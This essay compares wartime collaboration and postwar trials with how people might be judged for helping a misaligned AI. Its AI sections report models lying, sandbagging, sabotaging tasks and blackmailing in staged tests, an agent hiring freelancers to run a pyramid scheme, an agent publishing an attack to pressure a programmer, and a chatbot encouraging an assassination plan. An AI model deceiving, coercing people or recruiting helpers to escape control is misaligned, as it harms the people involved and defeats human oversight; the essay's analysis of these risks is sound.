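# Wartime collaboration and postwar trials as a model for judging people who help a misaligned AI

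## What collaboration means and why AI accomplices are compared with it

Collaboration, in the Second World War sense, is help that people living under an occupier give it, whatever their reasons. An occupier is a foreign power that controls a country or region it has not lawfully acquired. When the German occupation of Europe collapsed in 1944 and 1945, the freed countries had to decide what to do with citizens who had served the occupier, including ministers, policemen, factory owners, journalists and people who had denounced a neighbour. Courts sent some to prison or to their deaths, and many more lost a job or the right to vote. To decide who deserved what, lawmakers and judges had to rank the guilty, and historians still argue about the ranking.

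Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence worry about a similar problem, in which a powerful AI system one day pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people who built it and finds humans willing to help. A few of these writers already call such humans quislings or traitors. Both words imply guilt, which the courts of the 1940s spent years trying to define precisely.

### How Germany governed through local people

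Germany had too few administrators and soldiers to run most of a continent alone. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, treats collaboration by governments and private citizens as fundamental to how German-occupied Europe functioned. Germany wanted food, industrial goods, workers and public order, which existing ministries and town halls could supply more easily than a new administration could. So where the established elites were ready to cooperate, the Germans usually left them in place and showed little interest in the local extremists who hoped to replace them.

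France is the standard example. The government formed at Vichy after the defeat of 1940 hoped to keep French territory intact, and used the defeat to replace the republic with a dictatorship. It needed people to carry out its policy. Franck (1942), a critic of the regime writing during the war, thought collaboration would have been much more difficult, perhaps impossible, without the silent consent of the highest French officials.

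Businesses became involved in collaboration through trade. Germany settled its foreign purchases by "clearing", in which countries offset the value of the goods they exchange instead of paying for each shipment in money. German officials had first presented clearing as a way out of the debt crisis, but during the war it became, according to EHNE, a formidable means of exploiting other countries' economies.

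After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, it demanded more weapons, food, workers and soldiers from its partners. Resistance movements grew, and the old elites began to withdraw their support or cooperate less effectively. Local Nazi and fascist parties gradually replaced these elites. In Norway, Vidkun Quisling, who led such a party, became Minister President in February 1942, and Jonas Lie ran the police ministry. In France, committed Nazi supporters such as Joseph Darnand and Marcel Déat entered the government only from the end of 1943, under German pressure.

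Europe's Jews suffered the gravest consequences of collaboration. Where a government hesitated to act against them, Berlin sent specialists from the circle of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations. One of them, Theodor Dannecker, arranged the first deportations from France. But many governments were willing to hand over the Jews on their territory, and EHNE concludes that a crime on this scale was possible only with the help of governments and individuals. This is largely why "collaboration", which once meant simply working together, now sounds like an accusation.

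The English word "quisling", meaning a collaborator or a traitor generally, comes from Vidkun Quisling, who attempted a coup against Norway's lawful government on 9 April 1940, the day German forces invaded. How far he had conspired with Germany beforehand is uncertain. The Czech media historian Večeřa (2024) recounts in *'Seidler's List'* that Hitler had received him before the invasion, and that he met German intelligence officers in Copenhagen on 3 April. He probably improvised the coup after the Germans' original plan, which relied on the Norwegian government giving in, had failed. Because Quisling tried to seize power as the invaders arrived, his name is a poor description of a town clerk who kept doing his job under occupation.

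### Necessity, conviction and the limits of the word

In 1968 the scholar Stanley Hoffmann proposed a distinction that would separate the town clerk from Quisling. "State collaboration" arises from necessity. A government may enter into it, willingly or unwillingly, to keep public order and economic life going, in which occupier and occupied both have an interest. "Collaborationism" is the deliberate choice of an individual who shares the occupier's ideology and wants it to win. EHNE classes the Vichy government under state collaboration and people like Darnand and Déat as collaborationists.

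The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk instead divided collaboration into "harmful" and "useful" kinds. The same person can be classified differently under the two schemes. If a registrar with no sympathy for Nazism draws up an accurate list of his town's Jewish residents because his superiors told him to, he acts from necessity under Hoffmann's scheme, but his act is gravely harmful under Madajczyk's. Such categories are also difficult to apply because, according to EHNE, the boundaries were porous in practice and many of the most extreme collaborationists felt they were patriots.

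Historians also disagree about who counts as a collaborator. In 1995 the German historian Franz Wilhelm Seidler published a biographical encyclopedia of collaborators without first defining the term. Madajczyk objected that Seidler counted anyone who had acted in favour of the German cause. Večeřa takes up the objection and examines the doubtful entries using a definition from another German scholar, Werner Röhr. Röhr defines collaborators as people who respond to the occupation of their own country and have a social and political base that does not depend on the occupier. They submit to the occupier's policy, but the occupier respects some of their interests and tolerates their organisations.

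Many of Seidler's entries fail this test. William Joyce, who broadcast Nazi propaganda in English from Germany, betrayed Britain, but Germany never occupied Britain apart from the Channel Islands, so Večeřa calls him a traitor and a convert. The wartime Turkish foreign minister Numan Menemencioğlu made concessions to Germany on behalf of a neutral and sovereign state. The Indian nationalist Subhas Chandra Bose sought German help against British rule. Večeřa thinks Bose was closer to the opposite of a collaborator, because Britain was the occupier in India.

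The most surprising omission is Henry Rinnan, a Norwegian car dealer who worked for the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. He ran a gang of 60 to 70 provocateurs and torturers. They reportedly helped the Germans arrest up to a thousand members of the resistance, and they killed some themselves. Under Röhr's definition, Rinnan was an instrument of the occupier rather than a collaborator, because he represented nobody and had no following of his own.

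This distinction is a reasonable account of how occupation works. A mayor is useful to an occupier because townspeople listen to him, and in return the occupier has to leave him some freedom to act. An informer has neither that standing nor that freedom. But the distinction does not measure guilt, and Večeřa does not claim that it does. Rinnan did far more damage than most of the officials whom Röhr's definition would include. For judging people, it seems better to keep the wide definition, which covers both Rinnan and the mayor, and to remember that calling someone a collaborator does very little to determine what he deserves.

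### What a misaligned AI is, and why it might need people

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The UK government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described preventing such aims as an unsolved technical problem that is especially hard for highly advanced systems.

Misalignment covers a wide range of conduct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that existing systems are misaligned in a mundane way. They oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, lists more alarming behaviour. Models have lied, hidden their capabilities, sabotaged tasks and, in simulated scenarios, blackmailed people. It cautions that many of the worst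 examples come from staged tests, in which researchers give a model a goal and then introduce conflicting instructions or a threat of shutdown.

The wartime comparison concerns extreme cases, in which a capable AI system gains lasting power over people and uses it against their interests, rather than minor failures such as a programmer letting a chatbot's sloppy summary through. Experts disagree about how likely the extreme cases are. The UK paper reported that many thought the likelihood very low, while many others regarded a permanent and catastrophic loss of control as a real possibility. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, included autonomous AI systems that may evade human control among potential future threats in an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, though he said he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

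One reason such a system would need human help is that software has no body. The UK paper observed that advanced AI operated almost entirely digitally, and inferred that the most immediate risks lay in manipulating humans or exploiting software flaws. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives an example of how an AI might get around this limit. A user tells an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to make him lots of money. The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme. It writes the plan and the accounting structure itself, then hires people through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, to set up a company, arrange its financing and organise meetings in person. The user never meant to commit a crime and is shocked when he comes back.

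Another reason is that an AI has no legal standing, so it cannot own the company in that story or open the company's bank account in its own name. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a remedy called the "A-corp", a legal entity through which AI systems could hold and spend assets openly. Those assets could be legally confiscated if the system turned out to be misaligned. Part of the argument for A-corps is that sophisticated misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, and would do so less visibly without them. One likely way is through a human who lends a name and a signature, though better robots and different laws could make such people less necessary.

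Here the resemblance to occupied Europe is fairly close. Germany also lacked manpower and local standing, and it got both from the people it ruled. The people involved are less alike. The freelancers in the pyramid scheme bring no followers and bargain only for a fee. If Röhr's definition applied to them, they would count as hired instruments, like Rinnan, although what they did might be trivial and entirely innocent.

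### Helpers and accomplices

That last possibility requires a distinction that the wartime vocabulary mostly lacks. A helper is anyone whose acts assist a misaligned AI, knowingly or not. An AI accomplice is a helper who knows, or deliberately avoids learning, what the system is doing. The freelancer who registers the company because a client asked her to is only a helper. If she sees the accounts, suspects a pyramid scheme and asks the client to stop sending her documents, she becomes an accomplice.

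People under German rule could usually tell whom they were dealing with. Večeřa points out that the occupiers spoke a different language and that their uniforms often identified them at once. An AI that hires people online has no uniform, so whether its helpers knew whom they were working for has to matter more in judging them.

The line between knowing and unknowing help will not always be clear. The study materials for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) include a story about a man, Henry, who steals from a bank after an exchange with an AI system. In one version, the AI instructs him to get money quickly by infiltrating accounts at a particular bank. In another, it tells him only to generate money quickly, and Henry chooses the crime himself. In both versions, it emerges at his trial that the AI meant to use the money for its own political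 campaign. Henry knows that he is stealing and that an AI gave him the task, but the story leaves open whether he knew about the campaign. He is an accomplice to the theft either way, but one would want evidence that he knew about the AI's bid for political power, or deliberately avoided finding out, before counting him as an accomplice in it.

### Who has made the comparison

The historical literature on collaboration is very large. It began during the war itself, as Franck's article shows, and it now covers most of the countries that Germany occupied. The AI side is small. Writers on AI risk who speak of quislings have mostly done so informally, sometimes half in jest, to make the point that some people would side with a dangerous AI because they agreed with its goals or had grown attached to it. They borrow the name and leave the history alone. What wartime collaborators did, and how courts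 told one from another, does not come into it. (Science fiction has gone further, with stories in which humans who served machine occupiers face secret tribunals after the liberation.)

The language of treason has also appeared in politics. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (Remmelt, September 2025) relays a report by The Verge on a conference of American national conservatives, where Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, told the audience to treat AI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation". His charge doesn't cover people who might later serve an AI system, and it doesn't distinguish degrees of guilt.

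The UK government commissioned a paper to inform discussion at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, though the paper does not represent government policy. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* reported that the paper had imagined "AI sympathizers" setting a system loose, but the phrase is Gizmodo's, and the paper contains less than the article suggested. In discussing bad actors who might turn an AI against human control, the paper notes that some people regard future advanced AI systems as humanity's natural successors. It does not mention the war.

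Even so, someone who acted on that belief would look much like Hoffmann's collaborationist, since he would want the other side to win. Someone who only held it would not be a collaborator, because an opinion about who should inherit the earth does not help an AI do anything. Večeřa makes this point about the Swedes and Swiss who admired Hitler, arguing that they were sympathisers, however repugnant their views, and that Seidler was wrong to list them as collaborators.

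Other related studies, such as those on AI agents that hire people or on who caused a crime that an AI prompted, do not draw on the postwar trials. Nobody seems to have worked through the comparison in detail.

Such a comparison should test whether a ranking of guilt built for occupied countries gives sound verdicts on people who serve an AI. Applying that ranking could mean condemning people who had no idea what they were part of, or missing someone who did enormous harm in a way no wartime statute foresaw. The ranking may also have been unsound to begin with, in which case a close fit between the two situations would be no reason to use it again.

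## Why people collaborated

A court that intends to punish greed more heavily than fear must determine which motivated the defendant. Explanations of wartime collaboration usually start from opportunism, ideology and coercion. An opportunist serves the occupier for money, position or protection. An ideologue, whom Hoffmann calls a collaborationist, serves because he wants the occupier to win. Someone under coercion serves because refusing would bring too much harm to him or his family. People often collaborated for more than one of these reasons.

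### Opportunism

Much of the opportunistic collaboration in Marseille involved Simon Sabiani, a local political boss who did favours for people loyal to him. He led the city's branch of the Parti Populaire Français (PPF), a French fascist party. According to a New York Review of Books review of the historian Paul Jankowski's study of Sabiani, he could keep a friend's son out of compulsory labour service during the occupation by enrolling him in the PPF or in the Anti-Bolshevik Legion, which fought the Soviet Union. Some of his clients betrayed Jews in hiding to the Germans. Many of his clients stood trial after the city was liberated in August 1944, and some were executed. Sabiani escaped and died in Barcelona in 1956.

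Self-interest is a plausible motive in such cases, partly because the recruits rarely mention politics when they explain why they joined. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book on violence in civil wars, Kalyvas (2006) quotes a Marseille recruit to the French Waffen-SS who had gambled away his week's pay. His mother told him to recover the money or go to his father, and when he couldn't find it, he signed up. The story is embarrassing, which is some reason to believe it, but he may also have expected more mercy as a fool than as a convinced Nazi. Others wanted standing more than money. Kalyvas mentions a Frenchman who interpreted for the Gestapo and found that his power there soothed the humiliations of his adolescence.

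Businessmen's motives are harder to infer, because a firm that wanted to stay open had to deal with the occupier whatever its owner thought. *Ideološke osnove kolaboracije v Evropi med drugo svetovno vojno* (Mlakar, 2007), a Slovene survey of the ideological roots of collaboration, contrasts the carmaker Renault with the tyre maker Michelin. In Mlakar's account, Renault volunteered to build tanks for the Germans, while Michelin was in touch with the resistance but still had to come to an arrangement with the occupation authorities to run his business. The order books of two such firms might look much alike, so better evidence of motive is who made the first approach and what else the owner was doing at the time.

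### Ideology

Léon Degrelle led the Rexists, a fascist movement in French-speaking Belgium that existed before the occupation. According to Mlakar, his models were Mussolini, Franco and Salazar, and he wanted an authoritarian state organised by trades and professions. He formed a Walloon legion and went with it to the Eastern Front, where it suffered very heavy losses. He could have found a safer post, which suggests that he collaborated out of conviction rather than opportunism.

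Even Degrelle's beliefs moved closer to Berlin's, however. He first wanted an enlarged federation of Flemings and Walloons, but ended by declaring the Walloons a Germanic people whose country belonged in the Reich. The change was convenient, since he needed Hitler's favour, but he does seem to have cared about the cause. At a meeting of European National Socialists in Vienna in December 1944, with the war nearly lost, he asked the leadership to tell them what they were fighting for as well as against, but got no answer.

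Flemish nationalists could advance both their cause and their careers by collaborating. Their largest party, the Vlaamsch Nationaal Verbond, hoped for Flemish independence and eventually a union of all Dutch speakers. The Germans favoured the Flemings from the start, sending Flemish prisoners of war home while keeping the Walloons in captivity. Party members soon held posts in the council of senior officials that ran Belgium's administration, and at every level below it. A nationalist who accepted such a post may have been serving Flanders or himself, and we can't tell which from the appointment alone.

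Anti-communism is also hard to separate from personal motives. Mlakar thinks that fear of Soviet domination mattered greatly in Slovenia, where violence by the communist-led partisans reinforced it. A man who joined an anti-communist militia after partisans killed his brother held a political opinion, but he also had a motive for revenge and good reason to be afraid.

### Coercion

The best-documented pressure on ordinary Frenchmen was the labour draft. Late in 1942, after an earlier recruitment scheme had failed, the Vichy government began designating "volunteers" for work in Germany. Early in 1943 it threatened whole groups of men with the Service du Travail Obligatoire (compulsory labour service). *In Defense of Fiction* (Jankowski, 1991) shows that the draft supplied recruits to both sides. Many men fled to the hills and became the maquis, the rural resistance. Others joined a collaborationist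 party because members were normally exempt. In Marseille, perhaps as many as a third of the members of the Milice, the paramilitary force that hunted Jews and resisters for Vichy, had joined to avoid the draft.

One recruit said he joined the Milice to avoid going to Germany, because his widowed mother, his young wife, a six-month-old baby, a grand-nephew and a sister whose husband was a prisoner of war all lived off his work. Other evidence supports such statements. Kalyvas, drawing on Jankowski's research, notes that some recruits signed up on the very day their summons arrived. Before the war, the PPF in Marseille drew on particular ethnic groups, occupations and neighbourhoods. During the labour draft it filled with young workers and unemployed men who had little in common except fear of being sent to Germany. A sudden growth in fascist conviction is unlikely to explain this change.

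The draft explains why these men ran much better than it explains where they went. Jankowski discusses this question through *Lacombe, Lucien*, a 1974 film by Louis Malle about a young peasant whom the resistance turns away. When a punctured tyre leaves him outside after curfew, he meets local auxiliaries of the Gestapo and eventually joins them. The film caused a scandal because it suggested that he might as easily have become a resister.

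Jankowski tests the idea against police and court files, and some of the people in them do sound interchangeable. In May 1943 gendarmes arrested a group of young draft dodgers in an abandoned farmhouse and described them as weak, gentle and easily led. In 1945 a court-appointed psychologist used much the same terms for a Marseille drifter who had hurriedly joined the PPF when the labour service came for him in a dance hall. But similar men chose differently, sometimes after thinking about it. One recruit quoted by Kalyvas said that the Milice kept him near his work and family, while leaving for an unknown maquis might have brought reprisals on them. He was under real pressure, but he had compared his options. The courts later had to decide whether that should count as duress.

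### Elster's profiles and Večeřa's types

The same three motives could describe many people who have little else in common, and some scholars have looked for a fuller description. In *Wrongdoers*, the fifth chapter of *Closing the Books*, Elster (2004) builds psychological profiles of wrongdoers from their character, motives and background. He separately treats justifications, which are claims that an act was morally required rather than wrong. This separation is useful because an ambitious official may have a good justification for staying in his post, while a frightened one may have none.

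A defendant's background can also change a verdict when the act and the motive are already clear. Elster gives the example of the East German border guards who killed people trying to flee the country. A West German judge who considered what it meant to spend one's whole life under a dictatorship might well conclude that he differed from the defendant only in where he happened to live. Almost all the guards received suspended sentences.

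Večeřa (2024), in *The Forms of Collaboration during the Second World War*, classifies collaboration by conduct as well as motive. His main types are institutional, alliance, minority, ideological, opportunistic and subordinate collaboration. Minority collaboration has five varieties, ranging from the pursuit of a nation-state to self-preservation. Ideological collaboration may be extremist or programmatic, and opportunistic collaboration may be calculated or "affective" (driven by feeling). These are what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, deliberately pure categories to compare real people against. Večeřa expects real people's motives to be layered, confused and sometimes in conflict.

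Večeřa does not include coercion among his types. He treats fear as a constant under Nazi occupation, present in careful plans as well as in panic. That seems right, but if nearly everyone was afraid, proof that a defendant was afraid does little to explain why he informed on his neighbours when the man next door did not.

### Pétain and the veterans of Verdun

People also care whether their actions are respectable. In France, Marshal Philippe Pétain, head of the Vichy government and the most revered French soldier of the First World War, publicly endorsed collaboration. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2020) uses an accident of military history to estimate how much his standing mattered.

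Pétain took command at the battle of Verdun on 26 February 1916, largely because he happened to be available. On 1 May the high command promoted him out of that command, and the battle continued under other generals until December. The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun, with a few days at the front followed by a rest, so about half of the line infantry served there under Pétain. Joffre, the commander-in-chief, rather than Pétain, chose which regiments to send, according to the needs of the moment. Most regiments recruited from a particular district, so men from some towns served under Pétain and men from others did not, for reasons unrelated to the towns' politics.

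Towns whose regiments served under Pétain looked much like the others beforehand, as they should have if the rotation was close to a lottery. Across nearly 35,000 municipalities, the two groups had similar populations, and they had voted in much the same way in 1914, with similar turnout. Their overall death rates in the First World War were also similar, so a heavier loss of life is unlikely to explain what happened later.

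For collaboration itself the researchers used a list of 2,106 pages that they attribute to French military intelligence in 1944 and 1945. It contains 95,314 entries, naming people whom the compilers thought deserved investigation. Cagé and colleagues matched the names to municipalities and estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

log(collaborators per head) = a + b × Verdun + c × Pétain + controls + error.

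"Verdun" is the share of a town's regiments that fought at Verdun at any point in 1916, and "Pétain" is the share that fought there under him. The controls include the 1914 vote, the population and the department, so the comparison is mostly between similar towns in the same part of France. The estimate of c was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.019, or about 7 per cent more collaborators per head. The estimate of b was close to zero, so fighting at Verdun under another general made no detectable difference. Serving under Pétain at other points in his career also made no detectable difference.

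The effect was similar for joining fascist parties, for enlisting in German units or the Milice, and for doing business with the Germans. This is evidence against the idea that veterans had come home with a taste for violence, which would be expected to increase membership of the Milice more than of the parties. Money or organisational skill might explain some kinds of collaboration, but the researchers judged neither sufficient by itself. Their explanation is that Pétain and the men who had served with him made every form of collaboration easier to defend. It is hard to accuse a man who has risked his life for his country of betraying it, so his neighbours may trust him when he recommends something they would otherwise find shameful. The veterans also had a stake in Pétain's reputation, because the glory they shared with him would be diminished if he was a traitor.

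Joseph Darnand, who led the Milice, had fought the Germans in both world wars. He served at Verdun under Pétain, who later decorated him in person, and he escaped from a prisoner-of-war camp after fighting in 1940. He made approaches to the Resistance as late as 1943, but ended the war in the uniform of the Waffen-SS. Two days before his execution, he wrote to de Gaulle that his men's only mistake was "to have been faithful to a great soldier". He may have meant it, but as a condemned man he also had reason to want de Gaulle to believe it.

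French historians attacked the study while it was still a working paper. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the dispute in a blog post with the same title, *Heroes and Villains* (2024). One objection is that the army had thoroughly mixed its regiments by 1916. The historians found that only 10 per cent of the 1914-class infantrymen who passed through the Châteauroux recruiting office and died by the end of 1916 died in the town's own regiment. Cagé and colleagues replied that mixing would make them underestimate the true effect. Gelman accepts that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration, but adds that a weaker signal is harder to distinguish from noise and other regional differences.

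The list is also a weakness. It includes 9,403 people from the PPF, which the historians estimate had between 40,000 and 50,000 members. The average municipality has 2.42 listed collaborators, and the effect is about 0.6 of a person. Gelman observes that the towns might differ only in how likely their collaborators were to get onto the list. The economic result looks especially fragile, since only 1,550 people, fewer than 2 per cent of the entries, are listed as economic collaborators.

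The voting results are more reliable because they don't depend on the list, though they do depend on the link between towns and regiments. The final version, *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023), found that the towns diverged politically after the war, particularly once Pétain began to voice authoritarian views openly. According to passages Gelman reproduces from the article, the left's vote share was already 11.1 per cent lower in these towns in 1919. The towns swung 7 percentage points to the right between the two rounds of the 1936 election, after Pétain gave a front-page interview against the left.

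Relying on the 7 per cent figure would be unwise. The votes give some support to the broader claim, which seems plausible, that a trusted leader can make collaboration respectable for people with quite different reasons to collaborate. The study could not measure Pétain's influence on France as a whole, because people in every town knew who he was. His total effect may therefore have been much larger than the difference between towns.

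### Following whoever controls the territory

Kalyvas gives more weight to control than to respectability or belief. He argues that the more firmly an armed power controls an area, the more its inhabitants will collaborate with it, largely regardless of whom they preferred before the war. Preferences may help decide who gains control at first. As the fighting goes on, control increasingly determines how people behave, and if that control lasts long enough, they may come to prefer whoever holds it.

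Force only partly explains why people collaborated. A power in firm control can punish disobedience, but it can also protect its helpers from the other side's revenge, hand out benefits and watch what people do. Its threats and promises are more believable because it looks likely to stay. Over the years, joining its forces may come to seem natural for a young man. Kalyvas's account of wartime France fits this pattern. Young men avoiding the labour draft were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside. A century and a half earlier, in the western French department of Ille-et-Vilaine, staunchly republican villages turned against the Revolution when its enemies took over the countryside.

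Such cases don't show whether control produces collaboration or the other way round, and Kalyvas accepts that each reinforces the other. Forced resettlement during the Vietnam War is better evidence for his view that control produces collaboration. The South Vietnamese government and its American allies moved peasants out of areas where the communist insurgents, the Vietcong, were strong. Many of the peasants resented this so much that they became more sympathetic to the insurgents, yet most of them cooperated with the government once they were in territory it held.

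The Verdun data from occupied France offer a little support. Other things being equal, towns in the Vichy-governed zone had 6 to 7 per cent fewer listed collaborators per head than towns in the German-occupied zone, though here too flaws in the list may explain the difference.

Kalyvas calls much of his evidence anecdotal, and it comes mostly from civil wars, in which inhabitants face two armed powers at once. His theory is also better at explaining why a town complied than why one resident in fifty volunteered to hunt the others. Explaining the volunteers still requires personal motives, such as the gambler's debts or the Rexist's beliefs. But the theory gives a strong reason not to infer loyalty from cooperation. A mayor who served the Germans while they held his town and the Allies when they arrived may have had the same loyalties throughout.

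### When Germany began to lose

If people side with whoever seems likely to stay in control, collaboration should have shrunk as German victory became less likely, and some of it did. Most of France appeared to support Pétain in the summer and autumn of 1940. Cagé and colleagues cite censors' estimates, based on opened letters, that only 20 to 30 per cent of the population still supported the policy of collaboration after the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942. In the occupied Soviet Union, a partisan quoted by Kalyvas wrote in 1943 that the local population had been hostile when his unit arrived and that many policemen had fought beside the Germans. As the partisans' area grew, the people came over to them.

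Armed collaboration, by contrast, grew for a time. Vichy formed the Milice early in 1943, after the North African landings, and the labour draft then drove men into it. In Greece the collaborationist government authorised its first four battalions in April 1943, and most of its provincial units date from the following winter, spring and summer. As resistance movements grew, the demand for men to fight them rose, and more people had suffered at the resistance's hands or feared that they would. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities in the Montpellier region opened 4,352 letters that mentioned what the regime called terrorism, and 3,976 of them were hostile to the resistance. Some of the writers may have suspected that their letters would be opened, and even those who sincerely disliked the resistance did not necessarily want Germany to win.

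Some people also kept collaborating because what they had already done made it hard to stop. Cagé and colleagues argue that the Verdun towns still supported the regime in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was plainly losing, because the veterans had tied their reputations to Pétain's and every further commitment made it harder to abandon him. Kalyvas describes a cruder version of this from the civil war in Guatemala, where the army armed its village militiamen only after there had been killings between them and the guerrillas, because it could then trust them not to hand over their weapons.

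The date on which someone joined is therefore useful evidence, but it needs care. A recruit of 1940 may simply have been backing the likely winner. A recruit of 1943 probably was not, but this does not make him an ideologue, because 1943 was also the year of the labour draft. (Changing sides in the other direction became common enough that the courts had to decide what it was worth.)

### Motives as defendants told them

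Jankowski's figures for the Marseille Milice, as Kalyvas reports them, are a rare attempt to count motives from records made at the time. Between a quarter and a third of the men joined mainly to escape the labour draft. About 10 per cent wanted jobs and privileges, 5 per cent gave in to family or friends, and only about 5 per cent joined out of conviction. The rest had several reasons. Elsewhere Kalyvas reports that Jankowski estimated up to 80 per cent had mixed motives. The two sets of figures are consistent only if many of the men escaping the draft also had other reasons, which is plausible. The historian Richard Cobb praised the same research in *Loyalty to Simon* (1989) for recognising how many motives could lead one person to collaborate.

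The low figure for ideological conviction deserves some suspicion, because much of what historians know about these men comes from their trials. Defendants in 1945 had good reason to say they had acted from fear of being sent to a German factory, not admiration for Hitler. Kalyvas warns that people often cite coercion as their chief motive, and that this claim can be self-serving. Educated defendants made more elaborate claims. Maurice Papon, a senior official in the prefecture at Bordeaux, was eventually convicted of assisting in the deportation of about 1,500 Jews. Palgrave's *The Banality of Judgment* describes his defence that he had stayed in office to help the resistance and protect his fellow citizens. Police files on captured resisters have a similar flaw, because a boy whom Vichy's gendarmes had caught also had every reason to seem harmless and easily led. Some of the resemblance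 that Jankowski noticed between the two sides may therefore reflect what both had reason to tell their questioners.

Motives also changed after people joined. Kalyvas finds that villagers whom an army had forced into a militia could quickly come to hate the rebels, because the rebels then made the militia their main target. At trial, such a man's claim that he had been forced to join and a witness's claim that he had fought with enthusiasm might both be true.

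A court that grades guilt by motive faces all of these problems. It can check some facts without relying on the defendant's word, such as when he joined, what he was paid and whether he did more than his orders required. If he enrolled in the Milice on the day his labour summons arrived, the timing is good evidence of why he joined, but it doesn't show why he was still hunting resisters a year later, which the court would most need to know.

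## How people could come to serve a misaligned AI, and what the law says of them now

A misaligned AI could hire people without revealing itself, so a court would have to establish what a helper knew before asking why he helped. Existing criminal law works in roughly that order. It protects most people who did not know what they were part of, but it is much less clear about those who did.

### Five ways of coming to help

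Paid work with a hidden purpose is the easiest route to imagine, because it requires so little of the person. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp points out that an AI agent needs only payment details and a login to hire people through labour platforms such as Fiverr. A site called RentAHuman lets agents post jobs directly. Jobs have included taking a photograph, tasting a food product and surveying a school in Haiti. In February 2026 an agent offered work to anyone who would meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Some users call the site a scam, and Krook treats it mainly as a prototype. The site is good evidence that the arrangement is technically possible, but it gives little indication of how many people would take such jobs.

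Other helpers would be opportunists who knew what they were doing and did it for the reward. A worker who discovers that his client is an AI running a fraud, and carries on because the pay is good, has much in common with the people who served the occupier through Sabiani's network in Marseille.

Threats from an AI would correspond to the coercion that some wartime collaborators faced. A system without a body can still threaten to reveal a secret, and in an Anthropic experiment that Krook cites, an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair. In a milder case outside the laboratory, a programmer reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had written and published an attack on him after he rejected its code. He thought it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. Embarrassment is much less serious than deportation to a German factory, but a system that controlled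 someone's savings, or could hire other people to hurt him, might be able to make threats closer to that in severity.

The remaining routes to serving a misaligned AI are believing that it should prevail, which is the equivalent of ideological collaboration in wartime, and becoming personally attached to it, which is harder to classify.

The unwitting worker doesn't fit any of the three motives, because she never decided to help a misaligned AI. She resembles an opportunist in that she registered a company or collected a parcel for money. But a wartime opportunist knowingly traded his help to the occupier, and she doesn't know that anything like an occupier exists.

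If she works for the same client for months, she may begin to suspect something but continue because she needs the income or because the client knows where she lives.

### Agreement and devotion

Informal writing about AI quislings distinguishes helpers who share the AI's aims from helpers who are devoted to the AI itself. In a deliberately silly example, an AI seizes a monopoly of nuclear weapons to make everyone manufacture paper clips. Someone who shares its aims thinks that plentiful paper clips and an end to war justify this. A devotee may have no interest in paper clips but takes the AI's side after confiding in it for years. The same person could have both motives.

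Ideology is also the closest match for the devotee, because he too wants the AI to win, but he has no doctrine. The French veterans who followed Pétain may be a better comparison, because much of their loyalty was to him personally. But Pétain was a public figure whose followers could recognise one another, while an AI companion would win people over one at a time and in private. Its devotees would not need to join a party or even know that the others existed, which could make them hard to find.

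Most of the evidence for devotion is anecdotal. People fall in love with chatbot companions, and a Japanese man held a wedding with a virtual pop singer. These stories make it plausible that people grow attached to software, but they are weak evidence that people would commit crimes for it.

*R v Chail*, an English case of 2023, comes somewhat closer. Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness, created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika and talked to it at length. In December 2021 he told it he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this very wise, and later assured him he could do it. He was in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow when the police arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

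Chail was carrying out his own plan, however, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had one for him to serve. Krook uses the case to consider the reverse, in which the machine is the accomplice. Under English law, a person who assists or encourages someone else's crime is an accessory and can be punished as if he had committed it himself. Very little encouragement is needed. In *R v Giannetto* (1997) the Court of Appeal accepted that if a man announces that he is going to kill your wife, replying "oh goody" could be enough. A human friend who had said what Sarai said would probably have been guilty. The judge in Chail's case did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the liability of the company behind it.

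The case is therefore weak evidence about AI accomplices. It does suggest that a vulnerable person can take a chatbot's approval seriously enough to act on it, and a system with aims of its own might exploit that.

### Who answers when an AI organises a crime

Krook writes mainly about the "responsibility gap", a phrase Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. Matthias used it for machines whose manufacturers could neither foresee nor control their behaviour, so that it seemed unfair to blame the manufacturers and there was nobody else to blame. Krook thinks hired workers make the problem worse, because each extra person between the plan and the harm makes it harder to trace who decided what.

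His introduction announces three scenarios, but he works through five. The pyramid scheme described earlier is the case of a misaligned agent, which turns to crime while pursuing a lawful request. In another scenario, the user is a criminal who wants to rob a bank. He "jailbreaks" an agent, meaning that he tricks it past its safety rules, and it hires people for parts of the job. The other three cover a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users who each contribute instructions, and a network of agents that recruit further agents until the original request has little to do with the result. Krook's verdicts, which rest mainly on English law, are these:

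| Scenario | Is the user liable? | Is the developer liable? | Is the hired worker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Network of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

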